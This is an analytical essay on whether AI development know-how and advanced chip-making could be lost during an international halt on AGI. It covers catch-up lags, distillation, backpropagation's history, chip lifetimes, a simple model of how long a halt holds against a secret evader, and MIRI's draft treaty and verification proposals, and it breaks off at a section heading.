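Outsiders in 2026 are catching up with companies that still exist, sell their products and lose staff to rivals. The lag measures how fast people can follow a leader, which is easier than regaining a skill after every leader has stopped.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how AI developers catch up with the leaders. Researchers change employers, talk to friends at other firms, work backwards from public hints, and benefit from knowing that something can be done. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months using limited public information. Several companies released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, some with several times less training compute.

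Companies can also train a model on the answers of a better one, a practice called distillation. About 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) were enough to pass much of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning ability to other models. Epoch AI thinks the Chinese company MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of copying in this way. Google has complained that somebody prompted its Gemini model more than 100,000 times to find out how it works, Fast Company Middle East reports. Distillation can lose some of the original model's ability. On a test of difficult science questions, R1 answered 71.5 per cent correctly, a distilled model of about the same size 62.1 per cent, and a very small one 33.8 per cent.

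If a halt closed the leading companies' services, outsiders would lose this help, although they would keep the answers they had already collected.

Differences in computing power distort the lag in the opposite direction. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai did together, so some of the outsiders' delay comes from a shortage of chips rather than a lack of knowledge. Epoch AI also notes that an outsider who learned a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months for a training run, so an average lag of four months leaves only about a month to find out the method. Outsiders must have already been working on many of the same ideas or have learned of them before the release.

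The lags are good evidence that the secret know-how of 2026 gives its owners only a short lead while developers are still competing, but they can't show how much of it people could reconstruct after a ten-year stop. By then, former employees would have forgotten details, and nobody would have a newer product to imitate.

### Whether the core ideas would be reinvented

The history of backpropagation gives some idea of what would happen if the basic methods themselves disappeared. Backpropagation is the calculation that tells a training program how to change each parameter. Take a network with only two parameters, a and b, which turns an input x into an output y = bax. If the correct answer is t, the error can be written as:

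E = ½(y − t)²

The program needs to know how E changes when a or b changes. Calculus gives:

∂E/∂b = (y − t) × ax

∂E/∂a = (y − t) × bx

The term (y − t) appears in both lines. Backpropagation computes it once, at the output, and passes it back through the network, multiplying by each layer's contribution along the way. This takes about as much computation as a few runs of the network. Getting the same information by nudging each parameter in turn and measuring the error again would take one run per parameter, or a billion runs for a network with a billion parameters, every time the program adjusts them.

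Several people found the method independently. Henry Kelley in 1960 and Arthur Bryson in 1961 used an equivalent calculation for problems such as finding the best flight path. Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student, described the general form for any computer program in his 1970 master's thesis, without neural networks in mind. Paul Werbos described the method in his 1974 Harvard doctoral thesis and later applied it to neural networks. David Parker and Yann LeCun had each rediscovered it by 1985. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous with a paper in *Nature*.

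This is strong evidence that the idea would return. Anyone who knows calculus and has to adjust many quantities to reduce a single error has a reason to look for it. The discoverers shared a mathematical education, so they were less independent than isolated civilisations would be, but a halt on AGI would leave that education in place.

An erasure would also have to extend well beyond AI. Weather forecasters use the same kind of calculation as backpropagation to fit their models to observations, and aircraft designers use it to improve wing shapes. These forecasters and designers would preserve a starting point for recovering backpropagation, as masons did for concrete.

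People can also have an idea for a long time without making much of it. More than 25 years passed between Kelley's paper and the one in *Nature*. For much of that time, few researchers thought neural networks worth pursuing, and computers were too slow to show what the networks could do. These obstacles delayed progress more than the difficulty of the mathematics did. After a halt, people would know from the first decades of deep learning that the effort is worthwhile.

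Backpropagation would be easy to reinvent because it follows directly from calculus. The transformer follows less directly from mathematics. Other researchers had already used attention, its central mechanism, in translation systems by 2014, which suggests that something similar would have emerged without Google's paper. Nobody can say how soon, because the paper spread so quickly that no one had the chance to invent the transformer independently. The recipes for today's best models are even harder to derive mathematically, because they combine many small choices that engineers settled by experiment. Reinventing them would mean repeating a large share of those experiments, though not in the same order or with the same results.

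### AI models as carriers of know-how

A language model may be able to store some of the know-how of deep learning in a form that can also do the work. Smiths and rocket engineers had no such way to store their skills. The model was trained on papers, manuals and code, it can write a training program on request, and its file will last if people keep copying it. A novice with no teacher could ask it what to do next.

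How much this helps depends on how well models do research engineering, the practical work of building and testing systems. OpenAI's PaperBench test, from April 2025, measured how well models could rebuild the results of 20 machine-learning papers without seeing the original code. The best model scored 21 per cent. On a smaller set of papers, doctoral students reached about 41 per cent after 48 hours. One of OpenAI's models was ahead of the students at first because it wrote code faster, but it gained little from extra time, and the students overtook it after about a day. Models have improved greatly since then, so they can now do at least this well.

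Most of the evidence from 2026 comes from related kinds of software work. Epoch AI lists a report from October in which GLM-5.3, a model that anyone can download, did the skilled work of turning published repairs to the Firefox browser into working attacks on unpatched versions, for about $1,000 each. The earlier GLM-5.2 was tested on AISI's simulated attack, which has 32 steps and which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. It kept pace with a leading closed model for 11 steps and then stalled. AISI cannot tell whether it lacked a particular skill or the ability to sustain a long plan. In April, Epoch AI judged that companies' use of their own models for AI research had brought gains that were perhaps noticeable but not "game-changing", and expected that to change within a few years.

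#### Whether a model can hold tacit knowledge

Philosophers and sociologists disagree about whether a model can hold tacit knowledge. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that it can, using the philosopher Martin Davies's definition. On that definition, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if nothing in it states the rule, but some internal structure corresponds to the rule and causes the system to behave in line with it. Behaviour that fits the rule is not enough by itself.

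Her main example comes from Kevin Meng and colleagues, who in 2022 found where a language model linked the Eiffel Tower to Paris and changed the link to Berlin. The model's other answers changed to match, and it described people passing the Brandenburg Gate on their way to the tower. If the model had memorised each sentence separately, its answers would not have changed together. Budding calls the evidence convincing but preliminary, and says only that some models may meet the definition.

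In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) draw a more sceptical conclusion from studies of working scientists. Harry Collins, a sociologist who has spent 45 years among physicists searching for gravitational waves, sent some of them a competent-looking paper that attacked their methods. They decided not to pursue it, partly because of its style and because they had never heard of the journal or the author. Collins and Thorne argue that scientists acquire such judgement mainly by talking within small groups of experts, and that models trained on written text have no access to those conversations.

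They also describe an early type of laser. Builders who worked from the circuit diagram naturally put a heavy component on the bench, and the laser failed. Builders who had spent time with a successful group mounted the component upside down above the laser, as that group did. This kept one connecting wire short, which turned out to be essential. Some of them had a working laser before they knew why the arrangement worked, and the explanation was published only later.

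Much of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "tacit". Budding uses it for the way a model stores a rule, while Collins and Thorne use it for practices that a community passes on but has not written down. A model could meet Budding's definition for everything in its training text and still give a novice the wrong advice about the laser, because nobody had published the right advice.

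The practical question for a restart is therefore whether a model's training data contains the missing practices. Deep learning is well placed here because its practitioners work in code and leave a written trail of messages, comments on one another's programs and records of failed runs. Collins and Thorne treat emails and texts between colleagues who know each other as a continuation of conversation. If a company trained a model on its own trail, the model would have much of the material they say it lacks, though it might not be able to tell which habits mattered. They accept that models with access to experts' talk could learn more, but think a model would need a structured apprenticeship and that uncontrolled exposure would be dangerous.

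Relying on AI models can also weaken the know-how that people hold. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) discusses a complaint by the mathematician Terence Tao that people now announce AI-generated results they cannot explain or answer questions about, which leads to fewer seminars, collaborations and newcomers. The paper cites a study in which experienced doctors found fewer growths in unassisted bowel examinations after some months of routine help from AI. In another study, programmers who learned a new software library with AI help understood it less well than those who learned without it. Two of the paper's authors work for the company that sells the memory hardware the paper recommends as a remedy, but these findings come from other people.

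If AI engineers come to depend on models in the same way, some of their know-how will move from their heads into model files. The files would preserve it, but a halt that banned running the most capable models would cut engineers off from it at once. Models that people had already downloaded would be much harder to take away.

### What it would take to lose the know-how

The ways people lost earlier techniques pose very little threat to the basic methods of deep learning, but a much greater threat to frontier skill, meaning the ability to build models as good as the best current ones.

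| Mechanism of loss | Basic methods | Frontier skill |
|---|---|---|
| Few holders | Tens of thousands of practitioners in many countries | Probably a few thousand people in a small number of companies |
| Lapsed demand | Small networks would keep their uses in medicine, translation and industry | A halt would end the demand directly |
| Vanished input | Ordinary computers are enough for small networks | Depends on large numbers of advanced chips |
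| Gaps in the record | Anyone can run the public code and see whether it works | Records omit judgement, and companies lock up the rest |
| Secrecy | Too late to impose | Already in force, and a halt could tighten it |

The basic methods would vanish only if people lost the papers, the textbooks, the code and the models downloaded to private computers all over the world. Everyone who had taken a university course in the subject would have to die or stay silent. Mathematicians, weather forecasters and engineers would also have to forget their related methods, or somebody would soon work the ideas out again. A law could not achieve this, and a catastrophe that did would probably destroy the computers too.

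Frontier skill could lapse after much less. Frontier training is secret, depends on tacit knowledge and is partly worked out by trial and error, so it already meets most of Maas's conditions for a modern lapse. A halt would add another, disuse. In criticalmaas, Maas is struck by how quickly skills and industrial capacity can fade after production stops, in some cases in barely more than a decade.

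For the know-how to lapse, the leading teams would have to break up and stay apart. As an invented example, suppose 300 people have run training at the largest scale and 15 per cent of those remaining leave for unrelated work each year. After five years 133 would remain, and after ten years 59. They would be out of practice, but Rocketdyne could still find experienced F-1 veterans after almost two decades.

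Even a team that had kept its records could run into trouble if it missed an unrecognised ingredient, as happened with the impurity in Fogbank. Training data could be such an ingredient, because the text on the internet changes and now includes a great deal written by AI models. A team that followed an old recipe with newly collected text might get a worse model and not know why. Using the original data would prevent this, if the company had kept a copy and the law allowed its use.

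Publicly available know-how limits how far a lapse in development could set the field back. Developers who resumed work could start from the best open-weight model and the published methods, which in 2026 were probably less than a year behind the leaders. This gap would be wider if companies stopped releasing open-weight models before a halt began. Alibaba has shown signs of moving towards closed models, and Meta has gone back and forth.

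The rest would disappear only if somebody deliberately deleted the companies' private code, data, logs and unreleased models. Companies have a strong commercial reason to keep these archives through a halt that they expect to end. If a halt left the archives alone, skills would fade, but the surviving records and models would make them easier to recover.

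## Whether advanced chip-making could be lost

Computer chips are the part of AI most like the F-1 engine and Fogbank. Anyone can copy a program or download a model, but making an advanced chip takes factories, rare machines, very pure materials and people who know how to run the process. If any AI know-how were lost during a halt, as older techniques were, chip-making could go first.

An AI chip is a processor that does a huge number of simple calculations at once. Most descend from graphics processing units (GPUs), which firms first sold for video games. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025. Very few companies manufactured them.

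### How firms make an AI chip

**Design.** Nvidia designs about half of all AI chips, and Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design most of the rest. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes how engineers decide what a chip should do, define its circuits, use specialised software to turn them into a physical layout, and simulate the result before anyone manufactures it. Nvidia and AMD have tens of thousands of employees, and a leading design takes a year or longer. Designers work from a kit of data about one factory's process, so they cannot simply send a finished design to a different factory.

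**Lithography.** Factories build chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. To draw a pattern, they coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical and shine ultraviolet light on it through a mask, which works like a stencil. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines. ASML depends on other firms for critical parts, including Zeiss for the mirrors and Trumpf for the lasers, so no single company has all the know-how.

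**Fabrication.** Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. Its factories deposit thin layers of material on the wafer, etch patterns into them, change the electrical properties of some areas, polish and clean the surface, and repeat the cycle. The whole sequence runs to hundreds of steps, and a defect at any of them can ruin a chip. The share of chips without defects is called the yield. If each of n steps leaves a share y of the chips undamaged, the yield is:

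Y = yⁿ

If making a chip takes 500 steps and each step succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time, about 61 per cent of the chips work, but only about 8 per cent work if the success rate per step falls to 99.5 per cent. These numbers are invented, but a real factory can likewise do almost everything right and still produce few working chips.

Machines do nearly all the handling, but IAPS notes that engineers still oversee and maintain the process and make it more efficient. Much of the unwritten skill is in that work. Engineers often can't predict which differences between two factories will matter. Intel dealt with this through its Copy Exactly policy, which has staff opening a new plant reproduce the equipment, materials and settings of the plant that developed the process. The Fogbank team had no working plant to copy, and was delayed for years because one ingredient was purer than the original.

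**Memory.** An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, made of stacked memory chips with connections running vertically through them. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of it. Epoch AI thinks this memory was perhaps the tightest limit on AI chip production in late 2025, when a Micron executive said the gap between demand and supply was the worst he had seen in 25 years.

Packaging, the last stage, joins the processor and its memory in one unit. For Nvidia's H100, the company's main AI chip of 2023 and 2024, TSMC mounts the two side by side on a base that carries signals between them. Packaging is simpler than fabrication, but TSMC also does it for most AI chips.

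### What chip designers do not write down

Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who work at Meta, New York University and Stanford, argue in *Academia x Industry* that the computer files produced in chip design leave out a great deal of what engineers know. Saving the files may therefore not be enough to preserve chip design, even though it looks like the easiest of these stages to preserve. They describe engineers who know why a team allowed an exception to a timing rule, how to work around power problems in one particular manufacturing process, and when a compromise is acceptable. Companies have been able to leave this knowledge unrecorded because the people who held it were the ones who used it.

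Chip designers are also harder to replace than programmers. They specialise deeply, in areas such as analogue circuits or verification (proving that a design does what its specification requires), and seldom move between fields. Universities can't easily train students in the whole process, since commercial projects last several years and companies keep them confidential. Firms share few designs, test records or bug reports, whereas programmers have billions of lines of public code to study. A flaw found in a chip after manufacture is far more expensive to fix than one in software.

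When an engineer leaves, colleagues have usually picked up some of what the engineer knew by reviewing designs and tracking down faults together. Lee and colleagues expect AI tools to reduce this sharing of knowledge, because engineers who supervise automated work do less of it themselves. They warn that if a chip company disappeared, much of its unwritten knowledge would be lost permanently. They recommend recording constraints and the reasons for them in a standard form that AI systems can read. Companies that do this before a halt will also have better records to restart from. The paper is an opinion piece and includes no measurements of these losses, so it is better evidence of what experienced designers worry about than of how quickly the knowledge would be lost.

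### Moving the skill to new places

New factories give some idea of how hard it would be to restart chip-making, because their builders have to establish the skill somewhere it did not exist. In May 2020, TSMC announced a plant in Arizona that it planned to open in 2024. It sent American recruits to Taiwan for a year or more of training. In 2023 it postponed production to 2025, saying that it could not find enough workers experienced in installing the equipment, and flew in technicians from Taiwan. By mid-2024, about half of the site's roughly 2,200 employees had come from Taiwan.

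The plant began volume production at the end of 2024, about four and a half years after the announcement. The head of TSMC's American business said that its yield was about four percentage points higher than at comparable plants in Taiwan, so skilled staff can reproduce the process elsewhere equally well. But TSMC could send people from its original plants, which were still running. Nobody could do that if chip-making had stopped everywhere. Construction and permits also took up much of the time, so the delay overstates how hard the skill is to teach.

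TSMC's first plant in Japan took less than three years from the start of construction to production, but it makes older kinds of chip. Japan's own attempt to return to making the most advanced chips is closer to a restart, since Japanese firms had stopped competing to make them more than a decade earlier. In 2022 a group of large companies set up Rapidus, with heavy government funding. IBM provided the basic process, and Rapidus sent engineers to New York State to learn it. The company made its first test transistors (the tiny switches that make up a chip) in July 2025 and planned mass production for 2027. Even with ample money and IBM's willing help, it planned to take five years.

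Lithography has been slower. ASML shipped prototype EUV machines to research centres in 2006, and chip makers first used the technology in mass production in 2019. Nikon, a Japanese rival, built an experimental machine and then gave up. Export controls prevent China from buying EUV machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype that produced the right kind of light but had not yet made working chips. The government aimed to make chips with it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

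Chinese factories have made fairly advanced chips with older machines, at greater cost. Huawei, which relies on this separate supply chain, accounted for roughly 6 per cent of AI chips in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Export controls, which also cover manufacturing equipment and memory, explain part of that gap. But even with the published physics, the patents, older ASML machines and experienced recruits, Chinese engineers have needed years to get this far.

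### How long the existing chips would last

If production stopped, developers would have only the chips they already had. Analysts usually measure the stock in H100-equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same total rated speed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the amount sold by the end of 2025 at about 20 million, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were installed and running.

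Most of that stock is new. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, sales have grown so fast that the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the total even if no chip ever wore out. Its totals therefore do not subtract retired chips, whose lifetimes it calls "a matter of controversy".

Developers stop training leading models on a chip long before it breaks. For designs from 2017 onwards, Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. Developers switch because newer chips do more work per dollar and per watt. If production stopped, there would be no newer chips to switch to, so owners would have much less reason to retire old ones.

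Accounting lifetimes have the same limitation. The Star's *AI's US$400bil problem* (2025) reports that before the AI boom, cloud companies typically assumed that chips and servers would last about six years. According to Fortune (2025), the investor Michael Burry thinks recent assumptions are too long and has accused large technology companies of understating their costs by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. The dispute is about how fast chips lose value while better ones keep arriving.

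Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019, provides better evidence about how often chips physically fail. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) analyses 19,319 of its GPUs installed before 2016. Of these, 1,127 lost contact with the rest of the machine and 3,093 had serious memory errors, making 4,220 failures, or 22 per cent. If every chip had run for nearly seven years, that would be a loss of about 3.6 per cent a year. The true rate must have been higher, because Titan had places for about 19,000 GPUs but used more than 30,000 altogether. Its operators must have removed thousands before they failed, so those GPUs had less time in which to fail. Five per cent a year is a reasonable round estimate.

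Titan's figure may not apply to today's chips. Many of its failures came from faulty resistors on the circuit boards, and few GPUs installed from 2016 onwards failed. But those newer GPUs had run for at most three and a half years when Titan closed, about the age at which one kind of failure had peaked among the older ones. *SSH-Net* (2026), a newer analysis of the same data, found that GPUs at the top of each cabinet failed sooner than those at the bottom, probably because of heat. Running chips cooler could presumably make them last longer.

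Records from newer machines mostly count interruptions. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025) covers two and a half years on Delta, a system with Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips, and estimates that operators of larger systems would need 5 to 20 per cent spare capacity to cope with failures. According to the blog panilya, a run on more than a million chips would stop every few minutes at the interruption rate Meta reported for Llama 3. Engineers can clear many of these faults with a restart, so the figures show how hard it would be to run old chips in large numbers, but not how many would fail permanently.

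The number of chips left after t years, if a constant share f fails each year, is:

N(t) = N₀ × (1 − f)ᵗ

N₀ is the starting stock, here the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. The table compares the Titan rate with two harsher assumptions. The first is that chips fail at the Titan rate for seven years and then wear out much faster. It is included because nobody has comparable data on older chips. The second is that the cloud companies' six years is the average physical life, which means losing about 15 per cent a year.

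| Assumption | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent fail each year | 15.5 million | 12.0 million | 7.2 million |
| 5 per cent a year for seven years, then 20 per cent | 15.5 million | 7.2 million | 0.8 million |
| 15 per cent fail each year | 8.9 million | 3.9 million | 0.8 million |

Even the 0.8 million chips left after twenty years on the harshest assumptions would provide a lot of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million two years later. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, on 25,000 A100s, which are slower than H100s. The remaining chips could support more than thirty training runs of that size at once.

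This calculation leaves out some things that would reduce the stock further. Chips need working servers, cooling and network equipment, and owners might scrap machines they were not allowed to use for their original purpose. Some treaty proposals would also limit or monitor chips directly. But operators could repair some machines with parts from others, and a later halt would start with more chips. The world's stock tripled in 2025. With three times as many chips at the start, 2.3 million would remain after twenty years on the harshest assumptions.

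### The case that chip-making would lapse

In a long halt, the skill to make AI chips could fade faster than the chips themselves. A handful of companies hold much of that skill, and people learn it on the job. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) cites a finding that young engineers who sat near more experienced colleagues received more feedback and later wrote better code. Nobody gets that kind of training on an idle production line. If chip plants lost accumulated experience as quickly as Lockheed's aircraft factory apparently did, nearly 40 per cent of it would be gone in the first year.

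The stages also depend on one another, a weakness that Greek fire shared. A factory without EUV machines can't make the most advanced processors economically, and a finished processor is of little use for AI without fast memory. During a long halt, any supplier could close, change its products or lose its specialists, and the loss of one could hold up all the others.

Chip-making has already become concentrated in fewer firms without any halt. Around 2000, about two dozen companies could make the most advanced chips. Rising costs drove most of them out, and GlobalFoundries, an American manufacturer, abandoned its most advanced process in 2018. Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel remained in the lead, though Rapidus has since tried to join them. The companies that dropped out still make older chips, so their engineers kept their general skills, but they would have to learn the leading processes from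 somebody else.

### Why it might not

The main weakness in this case is that chip-makers have customers besides AI developers. Advanced factories also make processors for phones and computers, and the memory companies supply carmakers and console makers. Even AI chips have other uses. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. Much of the rest ran systems that a halt on AGI would probably allow, such as those that choose which posts and advertisements people see.

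Continued demand would protect some stages better than others. Phone processors already use EUV machines and TSMC's leading processes, so lithography and fabrication would probably continue, though with less money for new generations. Packaging and high-bandwidth memory depend more on AI customers and would be more likely to lapse if a halt covered AI chips in general, but their makers would still stack and package other chips and could build on that work. The whole production base would lapse only if something stopped nearly all advanced chip-making, such as a war over Taiwan or an agreement much broader than a ban on AGI.

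Developers could also train models on older chips, without any new production. According to an analysts' note quoted by Fortune, better software has made the five-year-old A100 two to three times faster than it was at first. Another note mentions networks that pool idle chips in homes, offices and universities, which are slower than a single data centre but keep working when some of the machines fail. The main drawback of less powerful equipment is that training takes longer. A run that takes three months on 100,000 chips would take two and a half years on 10,000 of the same kind, all else being equal. That delay would matter most to someone breaking a halt in secret, who would have to avoid discovery throughout.

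A third reply is that the physics of chips is in textbooks and the patents are public. These records, together with surviving machines that engineers could take apart, make a complete loss very unlikely, but they would not make a restart quick. A patent must explain an invention but doesn't list the thousands of settings that give a good yield, and factories share their process data only under confidentiality agreements. China's experience with lithography suggests how much a rich country can achieve in a few years with public records, older machines and hired experts.

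The time a lapse would add to a restart therefore depends on how much of the industry kept working. If factories were still making advanced phone chips, the nearest comparisons are the Arizona plant and Rapidus, which suggest up to about five years for a new plant, and less if the old buildings and equipment were usable. If EUV lithography had lapsed everywhere, ten years is a plausible guess. ASML took thirteen years to get from prototypes to mass production, but its successors would know that the method works and might have old machines to study.

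None of this would erase the methods of deep learning or stop people from using them on the remaining chips. A shortage of new chips would limit the size of the models developers could train, and it would affect countries unequally. By Epoch AI's count, 72 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, so American developers could restart at a much larger scale while others waited for factories.

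## How long a halt on AGI development could last

Forgetting would mainly affect how long developers needed to restart after a halt on AGI, rather than how long the halt could last. The basic methods of deep learning are public and would probably outlast any halt that people have proposed, so a government could not rely on ignorance to enforce one. A halt would hold because people who knew how to continue lacked the chips, feared detection or accepted the rule. The United States, for example, has kept its nuclear bombs and test records but has conducted no nuclear test explosions since 1992 as a matter of policy.

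### A simple model of how long a halt holds

Suppose governments stop AGI development everywhere, but one evader continues in secret. The evader can try to build AGI once the training compute it requires has fallen to the amount the evader can gather. A simple model of this uses three numbers:

- G is the training compute that AGI needs when the halt begins, divided by the compute the evader can gather.
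- g is the factor by which the need falls each year as methods improve. If g is 3, AGI needs a third as much compute each year as the year before.
- c is the factor by which the evader's compute changes each year. It is above 1 if the evader keeps adding chips, and below 1 if chips fail or inspectors find them.

After t years, the ratio of need to supply has shrunk from G to G/(gc)ᵗ. The halt stops holding at time T, when the ratio reaches 1. Then (gc)ᵀ = G, and taking logarithms gives:

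T = ln G / ln(gc)

If gc is 1 or less, the ratio never shrinks, so by this calculation the halt never ends. The table gives T in years for some invented values.

| Assumption | G = 10 | G = 1,000 | G = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| g = 3, c = 1 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| g = 1.5, c = 1 | 6 | 17 | 28 |
| g = 1.2, c = 1 | 13 | 38 | 63 |
| g = 1.2, c = 0.8 | No end | No end | No end |

The speed of progress matters more than the size of the initial gap. Making the gap ten times larger adds two years when g is 3, but almost 13 when g is 1.2. To stop the gap from closing, inspectors would have to remove two-thirds of the evader's compute every year if g were 3, but a sixth if g were 1.2. Ordinary wear would not be enough. If 5 per cent of the evader's chips failed each year and g were 1.2, a gap of 1,000 would still close in about 53 years.

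The model is illustrative, mainly because nobody knows G. Researchers disagree about how much compute AGI needs, and some doubt that present methods could produce it with any amount of compute. The model also assumes that the evader learns of every improvement as soon as anyone makes it, and has the data and skilled staff to use it. T is therefore the earliest date when a well-informed evader would have enough compute, and AGI might take longer.

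If people lost methods that save compute, so that AGI needed more of it each year, g in the model would be below 1. This could not continue for long, because an evader could always fall back on published methods and open-weight models. Suppose the companies' secret methods needed a third of the compute that the published ones did. Losing them would triple G once, which would lengthen the halt by one year if g were otherwise 3, and by six years if it were 1.2.

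### Estimates of algorithmic progress

The best-known estimate of g for language models comes from Epoch AI. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues collected more than 200 results on standard tests of text prediction from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the training compute needed to reach a given score had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. An eight-month halving time makes g about 2.8, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. If G is 1,000 and c is 1, a halt would last 4 to 12 years at these rates.

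Progress in image recognition was slower. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found in 2020 that researchers needed 44 times less compute to match a 2012 network than its makers had used. The compute needed had halved every 16 months, so g was about 1.7.

These rates might not hold during a halt. The past gains came from thousands of researchers who had more chips for experiments every year and published much of what they found. A halt would remove many of the researchers, most of the chips and some of the publishing. If progress ran at a sixth of its old speed, g would fall from 3 to about 1.2, the sixth root of 3, and the halt would last six times as long.

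How much of this slowdown would come from restricting chips alone is disputed. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that campaigns for a halt, catalogued 36 improvements behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He estimated that about half of them could have been developed on no more than eight H100 chips. This result is more credible because it went against his organisation's hopes for chip limits. However, a method that worked in a small experiment may have mattered only because somebody later tried it at full size, which a halt would prevent.

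Small groups evading a halt might gain less from better algorithms than the headline rate implies. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues ran small experiments on many of the improvements made since 2012. They could explain only a small part of the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that Epoch AI's estimate implies for 2012 to 2023. Most of the gain they could explain came from the switch to the transformer, whose advantage over older networks grows with the amount of compute. Someone working in secret with few chips would get less from such a method than a company with a giant data centre.

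Other factors could make progress faster. AI models now do part of the work of AI research, and if a halt left them running, someone evading it could still use them. Progress also comes in jumps. Epoch AI estimated that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. An equally large discovery during a halt would shorten it by about two years if g were otherwise 3, but by almost 11 years if g were 1.2. Past averages are therefore weak evidence that a halt would last for decades, because a single discovery removes more years when average progress is slow.

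### A draft treaty

The most detailed plan for a halt comes from MIRI's Technical Governance Team. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would stop AI progress before anyone built AGI able to automate AI research, because such a system might quickly produce superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every intellectual task.

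The draft would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ calculations. Inspectors would approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and smaller ones would need no permission. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, so the rule would forbid a new run of that size. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

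By a rough calculation, sixteen H100s running for a year at half their top speed would do about 5 × 10²³ calculations. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, one of the largest models of 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ to train. If AGI needed no more than that, an evader with 16 chips would start with G at about 1,000. A state that hid 16,000 chips would start with G at 1, and by this measure the halt would not hold. The plan therefore depends on finding the chips that already exist, which Scher and colleagues expect to take intelligence work, supply records, inspections and whistleblowers.

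Limits on chips would also become less effective as methods improved. Scher and colleagues assume that training a model of a given capability will need about a third as much compute each year, so the smallest cluster worth monitoring would shrink at the same rate. After two and a half years, a single H100 would do the work of the original 16. Inspectors would eventually have to watch home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider undesirable even if it were possible. They therefore want to ban research that would make general AI more capable, although they call restricting research "normally a bad idea". They also worry about a sudden advance like the transformer, and about methods other than deep learning that might need far less compute.

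The treaty would leave most know-how intact. People could keep using existing models, and engineers could still build narrow systems such as those in self-driving cars. They could also train medium-sized models with approved methods, so ordinary deep learning skills would stay in practice. The ban would apply to new methods. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to the forbidden research, few enough for governments to interview many of them. But a researcher needs only paper and a few chips to work out an idea, and Scher and colleagues do not explain in detail how an inspector would tell forbidden thinking from permitted thinking.

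They intend the halt to last until experts agree that superintelligence would be safe, which they say could take decades. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. If the United States stopped alone, they estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up with the American frontier in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. These estimates are for reaching the present frontier, and nobody knows how much further away AGI is.

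The team accepts that its proposed treaty might fail because of a secret state project or a country that refuses to sign. The coalition would respond with export controls and sanctions, and might then disrupt the work by other means. The team also concedes that governments are not yet willing to sign.

### Checking that everyone complies

States that distrust one another would want evidence that the others were complying with a halt. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) considered how a government could detect cheating by another well-resourced government. They advise inspectors to track chips, because a few companies make them, rather than rely on finding secret data centres. Developers are learning to train one model across many separate sites, so a government that cheated would not need one large building.

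Inspectors could begin with low-technology methods, such as visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. One proposal would limit the speed at which groups of chips exchange data with the outside, leaving enough bandwidth for users' questions and answers but too little for a large training run. Another would attach a secure processor to each chip to record its activity. Scher and Thiergart thought that one version could be ready in less than two years.

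They judged that states could probably verify many agreements even at short notice, given strong political will and physical access, but that most of the technical methods still needed years of research. They named algorithmic progress as one of the main difficulties. Physical access could also compromise secrecy, because inspectors who check that a company uses only approved methods may learn what those methods are. The draft treaty acknowledges that inspections could leak sensitive information.

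### Restricting research by law

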